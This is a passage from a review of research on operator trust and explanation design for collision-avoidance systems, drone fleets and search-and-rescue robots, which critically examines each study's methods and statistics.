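Some aircraft systems have to act before anyone can read an explanation, because the pilot may be unconscious or about to hit a mountain. According to Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust*, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System briefly takes over the controls and corrects the flight path if, for example, a pilot has lost consciousness under high acceleration.

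*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that three things contributed to test pilots' trust in the system: its designers made sure it did not activate needlessly, they gave it an escape maneuver much like the one a pilot would choose, and training let pilots see and verify that it was reliable. All three can be in place before an emergency, so for drones that must sometimes act without notice, training and predictable maneuvers may matter more than the wording of any alert. However, this was a case study of test pilots and does not show how much each factor contributed.

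Most pilots will have little experience of a system that acts only in emergencies, so they may have to judge it by what others say. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of the field study reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They asked about the system's reputation and the stories told about it, as well as the pilots' understanding of it. A designer might give drone operators an accurate account of past activations, including unnecessary ones.

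Pilots want reasons when they have time to think. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) cites earlier work on what puzzles pilots about their flight computers, namely why the computer took its last action, what it is doing now and what it will do next. These questions correspond closely to the reasons, current actions and predictions in the SAT model. Dao (2015) reports that pilots who used an emergency-landing recommender found it helpful under high workload but wanted better explanations of its recommendations.

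NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends a route and runway when an aircraft has a problem such as damage or bad weather. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better wind and weather. Those who chose a longer but worse runway tended to crash fatally. The researchers suspected that these pilots might have chosen differently if the display had made the risks clearer.

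Their own study tested this idea with 12 commercial pilots and three displays. The first gave basic information, the second added an estimate of the risk, and the third added the reasoning behind that estimate. The type of display affected how much pilots trusted the planner.

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues followed this with a more realistic simulation in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground dispatchers, each finding new destinations for six aircraft at a time in six scenarios. The displays again showed a recommendation alone, a recommendation with its chance of success, or a recommendation with both its chance of success and the reasons for it. Pilots could look up the underlying information with all three displays.

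With more transparent displays, pilots trusted the planner more, accepted its recommendations more often, and were less likely to check them or explore alternatives. They checked more when the landing was risky, which suggests they were still paying attention to the stakes.

Sadler and colleagues present these results as support for transparency, but the results don't show that pilots relied on the planner correctly. The planner always recommended the best option by its own calculations, even when every option was risky. Agreement therefore looked like success, and pilots had no planted errors to catch. If the planner had used an outdated weather report, the same drop in checking could have been dangerous.

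A risk message that gives a probability should also say what failure means. One example gave a 55 percent chance of successfully completing the approach and landing. The remaining 45 percent was the chance of having to break off the approach and try again, but a reader could take it as the chance of crashing. Airline pilots may well have understood the message, but a less experienced drone operator might not.

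### One operator, many aircraft

Pilots in a recent study lost track of individual drones well before they lost track of the mission. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality interface that shows drones flying around a miniature city. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, each used it to supervise fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times to ask the pilots what was happening and what would happen next.

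| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The last row may understate the largest fleet's efficiency. Fifteen drones covered about 480 of the site's 532 points, so they may have been running out of places to inspect. Larger fleets also had more GPS failures, as they would in reality, so the extra workload did not come only from having more drones to watch.

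With five drones, the pilots could adjust routes to improve the inspection, but with 15 they left more to the automation and mainly responded to problems. One pilot said that five would be comfortable in the real world, ten would be "pushing it," and 15 was only for a simulator.

They also suggested what the system should report and when. One pilot in an earlier trial wanted to hear only about complex errors that needed a person to solve them. Others wanted to know before takeoff where each drone would go, or to supervise drones in groups, such as all those inspecting the same building. These preferences are evidence against showing full reasons for every drone all the time, which seemed the better default when students had one recommendation to judge. A designer could instead show one line per group and give full reasons for any drone that has a problem or that the operator selects. Xu and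 colleagues did not compare messages or measure trust, so this is only a suggestion.

In a simulated tornado response, 28 people supervised four or eight drones that found survivors and delivered supplies (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*). Results were worse with eight drones, but those missions also covered almost twice the area and had more no-fly zones, so the number of drones was not the only difference.

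The quality of the system's recommended routes switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. A poor route might send a drone through smoke. Participants could inspect a route before accepting it, or click "accept" without looking and let the system choose a recommendation at random. They showed more trusting behavior, as the researchers defined it, when they reported more trust. Reported trust was therefore some guide to behavior, but it did not necessarily match the quality of the routes. Giving a plain reason for concern, such as "This route crosses smoke," might have helped participants notice the change, but the experiment did not test this.

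When an operator supervises several aircraft, one unreliable drone could also make them distrust the rest, which researchers call the pull-down effect. In *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (2024), Dolan describes a test by Joseph Lyons and others in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each monitored four uncrewed aircraft in a cockpit simulator. In four of the six scenarios, one aircraft made errors. Pilots did not trust the other three significantly less, though the faulty one took more effort to manage. Giving the aircraft different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference.

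This result is encouraging for designers who want operators to lower their trust in one drone without abandoning the fleet. But the study had only 13 pilots, so it could have missed a moderate pull-down effect. Lyons also cautions that the study needs repeating in other settings. Less experienced operators may be more likely to blame the whole fleet, so a fault message should still name the drone and the failed function.

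### A video study and a triage trial

People who watched videos of two drones cared more about what the drones could do than how they looked, according to *The Role of Drone Appearance and Capability in Human Trust*, a 2025 University of Massachusetts Lowell study by Rezaei Khavas, Majdi and colleagues. The researchers recruited 180 people online and asked them to imagine mapping a ruined subway line. One drone, the Elios, had a protective cage and bright lights. The other, the Mavic, was smaller and quieter but recorded poor video in the dark.

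When people saw both drones in a dark corridor, 45 of 59 chose the Elios, and it scored about one standard deviation higher on two trust questionnaires. In bright light, where both drones recorded equally good video, 33 of 58 chose the Elios, which could easily be chance, and trust scores barely differed. When each person saw only one drone in the dark, the difference in trust was smaller, roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, because the Elios's better camera was less noticeable without the other drone for comparison.

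The published statistics contain errors. For example, the paper pairs a t-statistic of 3.16 with a p-value of 0.42, but a t-statistic that large would give a p-value of about 0.003. The main comparison in the dark probably stands, because a rough recalculation from the averages and standard deviations gives a t-statistic of about 4.4. The claims about individual features are weaker. The drones differed in their cages, lights, noise and shape all at once, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects. They estimated the importance of each feature partly by counting how often people mentioned it. The study supports the importance of visible performance, but it provides no evidence about messages because neither drone explained anything.

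In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) tested messages from an assistant they built on a vision-language model, a kind of AI that can interpret both images and text. During a simulated drone triage mission, the assistant interpreted what was happening, gave guidance and prompted the operator to coordinate tasks. Participants also did the task without it. The trust ratings were very high, but they are weak evidence.

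The participants' average trust in the assistant was 4.64 out of 5 after a task of about five minutes. But only seven people took part, and the score came from two questions, about whether the assistant felt reliable and whether it was predictable.

Saha and colleagues report no errors by the assistant and did not test whether participants would have noticed one. Participants' trust may have been justified, or they may have been ready to believe anything the assistant told them. Only a test in which the assistant sometimes gives wrong guidance could distinguish these explanations.

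Participants also reported less mental demand with the assistant (1.4 versus 2.3 out of 5), less effort (1.4 versus 2.4) and less frustration (1.9 versus 2.9). These differences are promising, but practice could explain part of them if people did the unassisted task first, and the paper does not report the order. It also gives no results for speed or accuracy. An assistant can make a task feel easier by doing part of it well or by discouraging people from checking. Saha and colleagues call for caution and recommend a larger study with communication delays, multiple victims and changing priorities. The drone intrusion-alert study can't supply the missing evidence because its reliance figures match those of an experiment on loans.

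### Which findings carry over

The table sorts the main findings by how well they hold for aircraft.

| Finding from earlier work | Does it carry over? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons help operators reject bad advice | Probably; the swarm results agree | Include reasons, especially for a system that is usually right |
| Performance strongly affects trust | Yes, where operators can see it | Send results, such as images, as well as status reports |
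| An explanation works best before the action | With changes | Explain planned maneuvers early, and cover emergency ones in training |
| Keep the fuller display on all the time | With changes | Show full reasons for one drone and summaries for the rest |
| Report only failures | Not over an unreliable link | Add a regular signal that the link is working |
| Stating a report's age can do harm | Untested with link delays | Say what the age implies |
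| Explaining a detour or refusal protects or restores trust | Untested in these aerial studies | Test it before relying on it |

Link delays are the most important gap, because they could reverse the benefit of giving reasons. A team could test this in a simulator by giving operators the same drone recommendations, some of them wrong, either immediately or 20 seconds late. Some of the late messages would omit their age, some would give only their age, and some would also explain what it implied. If operators reject fewer bad recommendations when they see only the age, the RoboLeader problem also affects drone operators. If the added explanation restores their performance, designers may be able to solve the problem by changing the messages instead of speeding up the link.

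## Applying the findings to search and rescue

A rescue robot that reports what it is doing helps its operator understand the search, and adding short reasons may help a little more. But in simulated rescues, better messages have not reliably increased the number of victims that teams find or save. Most participants were students or recent graduates, and many worked with a robot that never made a mistake, so the results are weak evidence of how a trained crew would handle a fallible robot in a real rescue.

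### What rescue robots do now

Rescue teams used robots at the World Trade Center in 2001, and later after earthquakes in Japan and hurricanes in the United States. *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports that these robots mainly scouted the damage and searched for victims, while highly trained handlers controlled them closely from a distance. That description is five years old, so it may understate what the newest robots can do alone.

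Sending in a robot first can save time because rescuers often have to wait to enter. Safety checks at a collapsed building can take several hours before they may start searching, according to Gabrecht (2016) in *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, which includes fieldwork with British rescue teams. But controlling a robot remotely demands a lot of attention. Bartlett (2015), in *Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue*, cites field research, including a study by Burke and others at a disaster training exercise, in which operators spent about half their time working out the robot's situation instead of searching.

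Autonomy could free much of that time, but operators who no longer steer may lose track of the robot. In an earlier study that Bartlett describes, more automation let operators watch the camera feed more closely, but they paid less attention to the robot's location and felt lost if they had to take over. An autonomous robot's messages would have to give operators the information they now get by driving.

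Messages from a robot to its operator are hard to design for rescue work. Crews may form at short notice, so the operator may know neither the robot nor the rest of the team. They spread out over a site where concrete obstructs radio signals and few people can see the robot. They are also short of time, and an operator who first used the controls that day can't understand messages that take weeks of training to learn.

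Bartlett estimated what autonomy might change by having people play both robot and operator. In each of 20 pairs, the "robot" searched a damaged office building in the video game Minecraft while the operator kept a map without seeing the screen. In half the pairs, the "robot" followed only explicit directions. In the other half, it made its own search plan and used its own judgment.

| Average result | Remote-controlled | Intelligent |
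|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 38) | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Rooms mapped correctly (out of 18) | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Operator's workload (0 to 20) | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Words spoken by the pair | 1,765 | 887 |

The drops in workload and talking are fairly convincing. The evidence for a higher team score is weaker, because the difference was statistically significant only after Bartlett adjusted for the pairs' spatial ability and employment. The abstract also reports better situation awareness for operators with the intelligent robot, but the difference in mapped rooms could easily be due to chance. Trust did not differ.

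The drop in talking could matter more at a real site than it did in the laboratory. At 150 words a minute, the remote-control pairs talked for nearly 12 minutes of a mission that lasted at most 15, and the other pairs for about six. Several crews sharing a radio channel could not each talk for 12 minutes out of 15, as two people in the same room can. A real robot would probably reduce talking by less, since the robot in the study was played by a person, who understands speech and damaged buildings unusually well for a robot. In the intelligent condition, both partners also had a copy of the map, which may explain some of the difference in talking.

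Eleven of the 20 operators numbered the rooms on their maps without being told to. They mapped an average of 9.7 rooms correctly, compared with 5.4 for the rest. The difference was on the border of statistical significance, and it may only reflect that careful people are more likely to number rooms. But shared room numbers take almost no effort, and "room 12" is quicker to say than "the room past the second door on the left."

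### Volunteering a reason or waiting for a question

A robot searching a collapsed building may have to leave its planned route for many reasons. Chiou and colleagues tested whether it should explain these detours without being asked. Their 60 participants, mostly young adults, believed they were working with an autonomous robot in Minecraft, but a trained researcher controlled it and sent scripted replies by text.

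Participants watched the robot's camera feed and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a floor plan from before the collapse. A wooden frame over the monitor narrowed their view. In each of two 20-minute missions, the robot encountered four blockages and four unexpected openings. The second mission added a collapsing wall and critical victims whom the team had to reach within ten minutes.

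The robot told everyone which room it would search next and whether a room was clear. There were 15 people in each of four groups, which differed in how the robot explained itself:

| Strategy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Always explain | The robot gave a reason for each detour and answered further questions |
| Explain if asked | It gave a reason only when the participant asked |
| Explain if asked, with training to ask | The same, but the participant began the training session by asking the robot a question |
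| Never explain | It replied that it was unable to help |

Chiou and colleagues added the training after pilot tests in which most people never asked the robot for anything. They point out that asking takes at least five steps: working out what is missing, forming the question, sending it, watching for the reply and understanding it. A message the robot sends unprompted requires only the last two. The camera feed may also have made some questions unnecessary, because someone who sees rubble in a doorway knows why the robot turned around. Drivers in the takeover experiment by Taylor and colleagues were also reluctant to ask.

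The training made people ask more questions, but mainly about the robot's status and location. They asked no more "why" questions than the untrained group, and their maps were no better.

The four strategies did not differ significantly in the share of victims that participants marked correctly (p = 0.73), map accuracy (p = 0.14), workload (p = 0.42) or trust. The group that always received explanations drew more accurate maps than the group trained to ask (p = 0.02), but this difference is not significant after a standard correction for the six possible comparisons between pairs of groups, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

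Chiou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that teams did best with a moderate amount of explanation and a robot that "pushed" information, meaning that it sent messages without waiting for a question. This conclusion comes from a separate analysis that pooled the groups and related each mission's results to the number of messages. The parts of its two formulas that concern explanations are:

Victims marked correctly: 0.46E − 0.23E²

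Map accuracy: 8.65E − 3.80E²

E is the number of times the robot answered a "why" question. If E is a plain count, the first formula peaks at 0.46 / (2 × 0.23), or one answer per mission, and the second at 8.65 / (2 × 3.80), or about 1.1. "Moderate" therefore means roughly one answer in 20 minutes.

One useful answer may have been enough. Alternatively, people who kept asking why may already have lost track of the robot, and their confusion could have caused both the questions and the poor maps. If so, giving them fewer answers would not have helped.

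The evidence for pushed information is also mixed. A moderate number of pushed messages was associated with better maps, but in the formula for victims, results first fell and then rose as the robot volunteered more. When the robot volunteered a reason, the analysis counted it as pushed information, not as an explanation. The analysis also treated each person's two missions as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

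It still makes sense for a rescue robot to send unprompted messages such as "Room 207 blocked by debris. Going to 209," because they save the operator from having to ask. The experiment doesn't show that such messages lead to more rescues, but it could have missed a real benefit. With groups of 15, it could reliably detect only very large differences, and the group that always got explanations had the least experience with Minecraft.

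The trust result is particularly hard to interpret. Chiou and colleagues call average trust "moderate," but they report an average of 2.83, and the scoring method they describe gives totals from 2 to 34. They suggest trust may not have varied because the detours were uncontroversial and the robot's goals matched the participant's.

### What reasons add to plain reports

In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022), Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman distinguished between a robot reporting what it is doing and explaining why. In an online experiment, 72 people each worked with a simulated robot, RescueBot, to find eight injured victims in nine areas and deliver them in the right order within ten minutes.

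RescueBot had four versions, each tested with 18 people. The silent version spoke only when it needed help. The transparent version also reported its actions and findings, with messages such as "Waiting for human at drop zone." The explaining version added reasons, such as "because previous victim should be collected first." The adaptive version gave most reasons only once and dropped less important messages when fewer than five minutes remained.

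Everyone did the task twice. In one version, the person and the robot had four victims each and could work almost separately. In the other, they had to deliver all eight victims together. The robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it needed the person's help.

The researchers paused each task twice to ask what RescueBot was doing, where it was and what it had found. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

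| RescueBot | Mostly separate work | Shared work |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% |

When the work was mostly separate, people knew much more about each of the three communicating robots than about the silent one. When the work was shared, they knew reliably more only about the explaining robot. They never knew reliably more about the explaining robot than about the transparent one, so most of the demonstrated benefit came from communicating at all. The two columns are not comparable because the shared version included questions about what RescueBot could not do, and the answers to those questions never changed.

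Participants trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one, but giving reasons did not raise trust further. Reasons did seem to affect reliance, since participants who found a victim first were more likely to leave the rescue to the explaining or adaptive robot than to the silent one. Workload and team performance did not depend on the robot's style, although teams with the silent robot tended to perform worst. The performance score combined speed, the number of victims delivered and whether they were in the right order.

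Shared work lowered trust, reliance and performance, and raised workload from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100. Mutual dependence is not the only possible cause, because only the shared version gave RescueBot its new limitations. For example, it couldn't carry a critically injured adult, which made it less useful to depend on.

The adaptive robot is attractive for a rescue team with little radio time because it did about as well as the one that always explained, while giving each reason only once. But this relies on the same operator hearing and remembering the reason. A relief operator will have missed the first explanation, and a radio dead spot may have blocked it. A field version should therefore repeat important reasons after a change of operator or a lost connection.

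### More trust without more survivors

In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kap (2022) tried to adapt a robot's explanations to the person leading the team. Kap first asked people to imagine leading the team and rank five types of explanation. On average, they ranked "feature attribution" highest in every situation. This type names the factor that most influenced the robot's decision, as in the invented example "Go around, because the roof is unstable."

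In the main experiment, 46 students and recent graduates led a simulated search for 21 survivors. For half of them, the robot alternated between the two types of explanation people had ranked highest for each kind of situation. For the others, it chose the type at random.

Leaders who got the preferred explanations trusted the robot more (5.32 versus 4.84 out of 7, or about 0.74 standard deviations) and said they understood it better. They saved 36.2 percent of survivors, compared with 34.4 percent in the other group, a difference of less than half a survivor that could easily be due to chance.

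Although these leaders trusted the robot more, they followed its advice less often, an average of 4.7 times compared with 6.2. Kap suggests that they understood the robot better. They may have used the explanations to reject poor advice, but they may also have rejected good advice, and these counts do not distinguish between the two.

The main experiment is also weak evidence for fitting explanations to a leader's role. In the first study, people's rankings did not change significantly when they imagined being the robot instead of the leader, so the main experiment in effect compared well-liked explanations with a random mixture.

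Another Delft thesis, *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork* (Guan, 2024), found no benefit even for trust. A robot told some of the 40 participants how much it trusted them and how this affected its decisions. These explanations made no significant difference to participants' trust, their satisfaction with the explanations or the team's performance, compared with a robot that described only its behavior. People who were more satisfied with the explanations did trust the robot more, but that correlation doesn't show whether satisfaction increased trust or the reverse.

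Trust and the number of rescues might not rise together, for several reasons. A leader who knows why a robot is clearing a doorway still has to wait for it to finish. In Kap's task, the time limit made it impossible to save everyone, and both groups got about the same amount of information in different forms. Verhagen and colleagues found that teams did better when the person knew more about what RescueBot was doing. Once they accounted for that knowledge, workload and the number of messages people sent, neither trust nor reliance helped predict performance.

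A designer who wants more rescues should start with information that changes what someone does next. In Kap's experiment, participants most often cited the robot's stated certainty as an influence on their decisions, and its time estimates also mattered. For example, an estimate that clearing a door will take four minutes helps a leader decide whether to search elsewhere first, even if it doesn't increase trust.

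### Robots that make mistakes

RescueBot never misidentified a victim, and the robot in the collapsed building made no errors. This may be the main reason explanations did so little for team performance. Explanations cannot help anyone catch errors when a robot makes none, as with the faultless robot in the scouting experiment by Wang and colleagues.

A robot's reliability probably matters more than how it explains itself. In the experiments in Gabrecht's thesis, reliability had the strongest influence on trust, workload and team performance. Explanatory feedback made a robot seem more competent and less prone to malfunction without improving performance or reducing workload, which is a problem if the robot really is malfunctioning.

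Gabrecht also compared semi-autonomous robots with a fully remote-controlled one. Only a robot with an average reliability of 97 percent significantly improved performance and shortened the mission, and Gabrecht wrote in 2016 that no real rescue robot was that reliable. For a less reliable robot, remote control may still be the better choice. When the task was complex, participants let the robot find more of the targets and missed more of its errors, which is worrying because real disasters are complex.

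People may follow a robot in an emergency even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided 26 participants to a room, and the researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot's directions during the supposed emergency, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier.

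Those participants were evacuees, not operators. They had no map of the robot's route and were not responsible for supervising it, and following a guide is a natural response to an alarm. An operator outside the building usually has more information, and it is their job to check what the robot does. The experiment is more relevant to what a rescue robot should tell the people it finds. If the robot has lost track of its position, telling them "Stay here, help is coming" may be safer than directing them to an exit.

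### Reasons an operator can act on

Some explanations come too late, or with too little authority, for operators to use them. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that an explanation creates a "transparency fallacy" if nobody can review or correct the decision. A display can meet a formal requirement to explain while leaving operators unable to check, challenge or correct the system's decisions.

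Suppose a drone ranks a casualty first and gives the reason "85% thermal match and motion." The operator can read this in two seconds, but needs to see the thermal image to judge it. They also need a way to change the ranking and enough time to do so. Without these, the explanation mostly creates a record that the operator saw it. Longo warns that the operator may then take the blame for a failure they had no real power to prevent.

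This ethical argument rests on a selective review of other work rather than an experiment, but it fits the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, in which transparency helped more often when people could intervene than when they only watched. The participants in the collapsed-building experiment mostly watched and recorded the robot's actions. Similarly, in the firefighting game where a robot declined to help, the player still had to face the fire alone even when the robot gave a good reason.

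The argument is weaker for plain facts. When a staircase is blocked, the operator has no decision to overrule, but still needs to know about it before sending a team that way. Challenging decisions also takes time, so a crew that questions the robot's decisions about every room will search fewer rooms. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator quickly reject a single detection or change a single priority while the robot continues the rest of its search.

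### From simulated buildings to rescue sites

Trained rescuers might need fewer explanations than students, because they already know why someone would avoid a leaning wall or search a stairwell first. They might also notice when a robot's reason makes no sense. But when a robot departs from standard procedure, they could be more surprised than students who have never learned it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because most participants were not rescuers.

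Professionals are difficult to recruit. Kap emailed all the teams of Lowland Rescue, a British search organization with about 1,800 volunteers, asking for help with the ranking study. After three weeks nobody had replied, so Kap invited people without rescue experience. Tanjim and colleagues did recruit health workers for their crash-cart exercise, but it tested a medical cart controlled by a hidden person, so it can't show how a rescue crew would supervise an autonomous robot.

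The form of the messages may not transfer either. Participants in Minecraft could sit at a desk and read text over a steady connection. A rescuer may be wearing gloves, watching their footing and listening for voices under the rubble. Text would occupy the rescuer's eyes and hands, and speech could drown out a survivor's voice. A short vibration might work better for announcing an urgent message, with the details on a screen for when the rescuer can look, but these studies did not test that.

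Missions on a computer also end after a few minutes, whereas a real search can outlast several shifts. Over a whole night, a crew might learn which of the robot's reports to doubt, or become too tired to check any of them, so the best message for a first 20-minute mission may not be the best one in the tenth hour of a search.

A training exercise could test many of these differences without putting victims at risk. Instructors could hide dummies in a practice building and have crews search it with a robot that reports either only its actions or its actions and the reasons for them. The robot should make a few realistic mistakes, such as declaring a room clear when a dummy is behind the door. The instructors could also cut the radio link for several minutes and switch operators halfway through. They would then count the dummies each crew found, the wrong reports the crew caught and the correct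 reports it rechecked.
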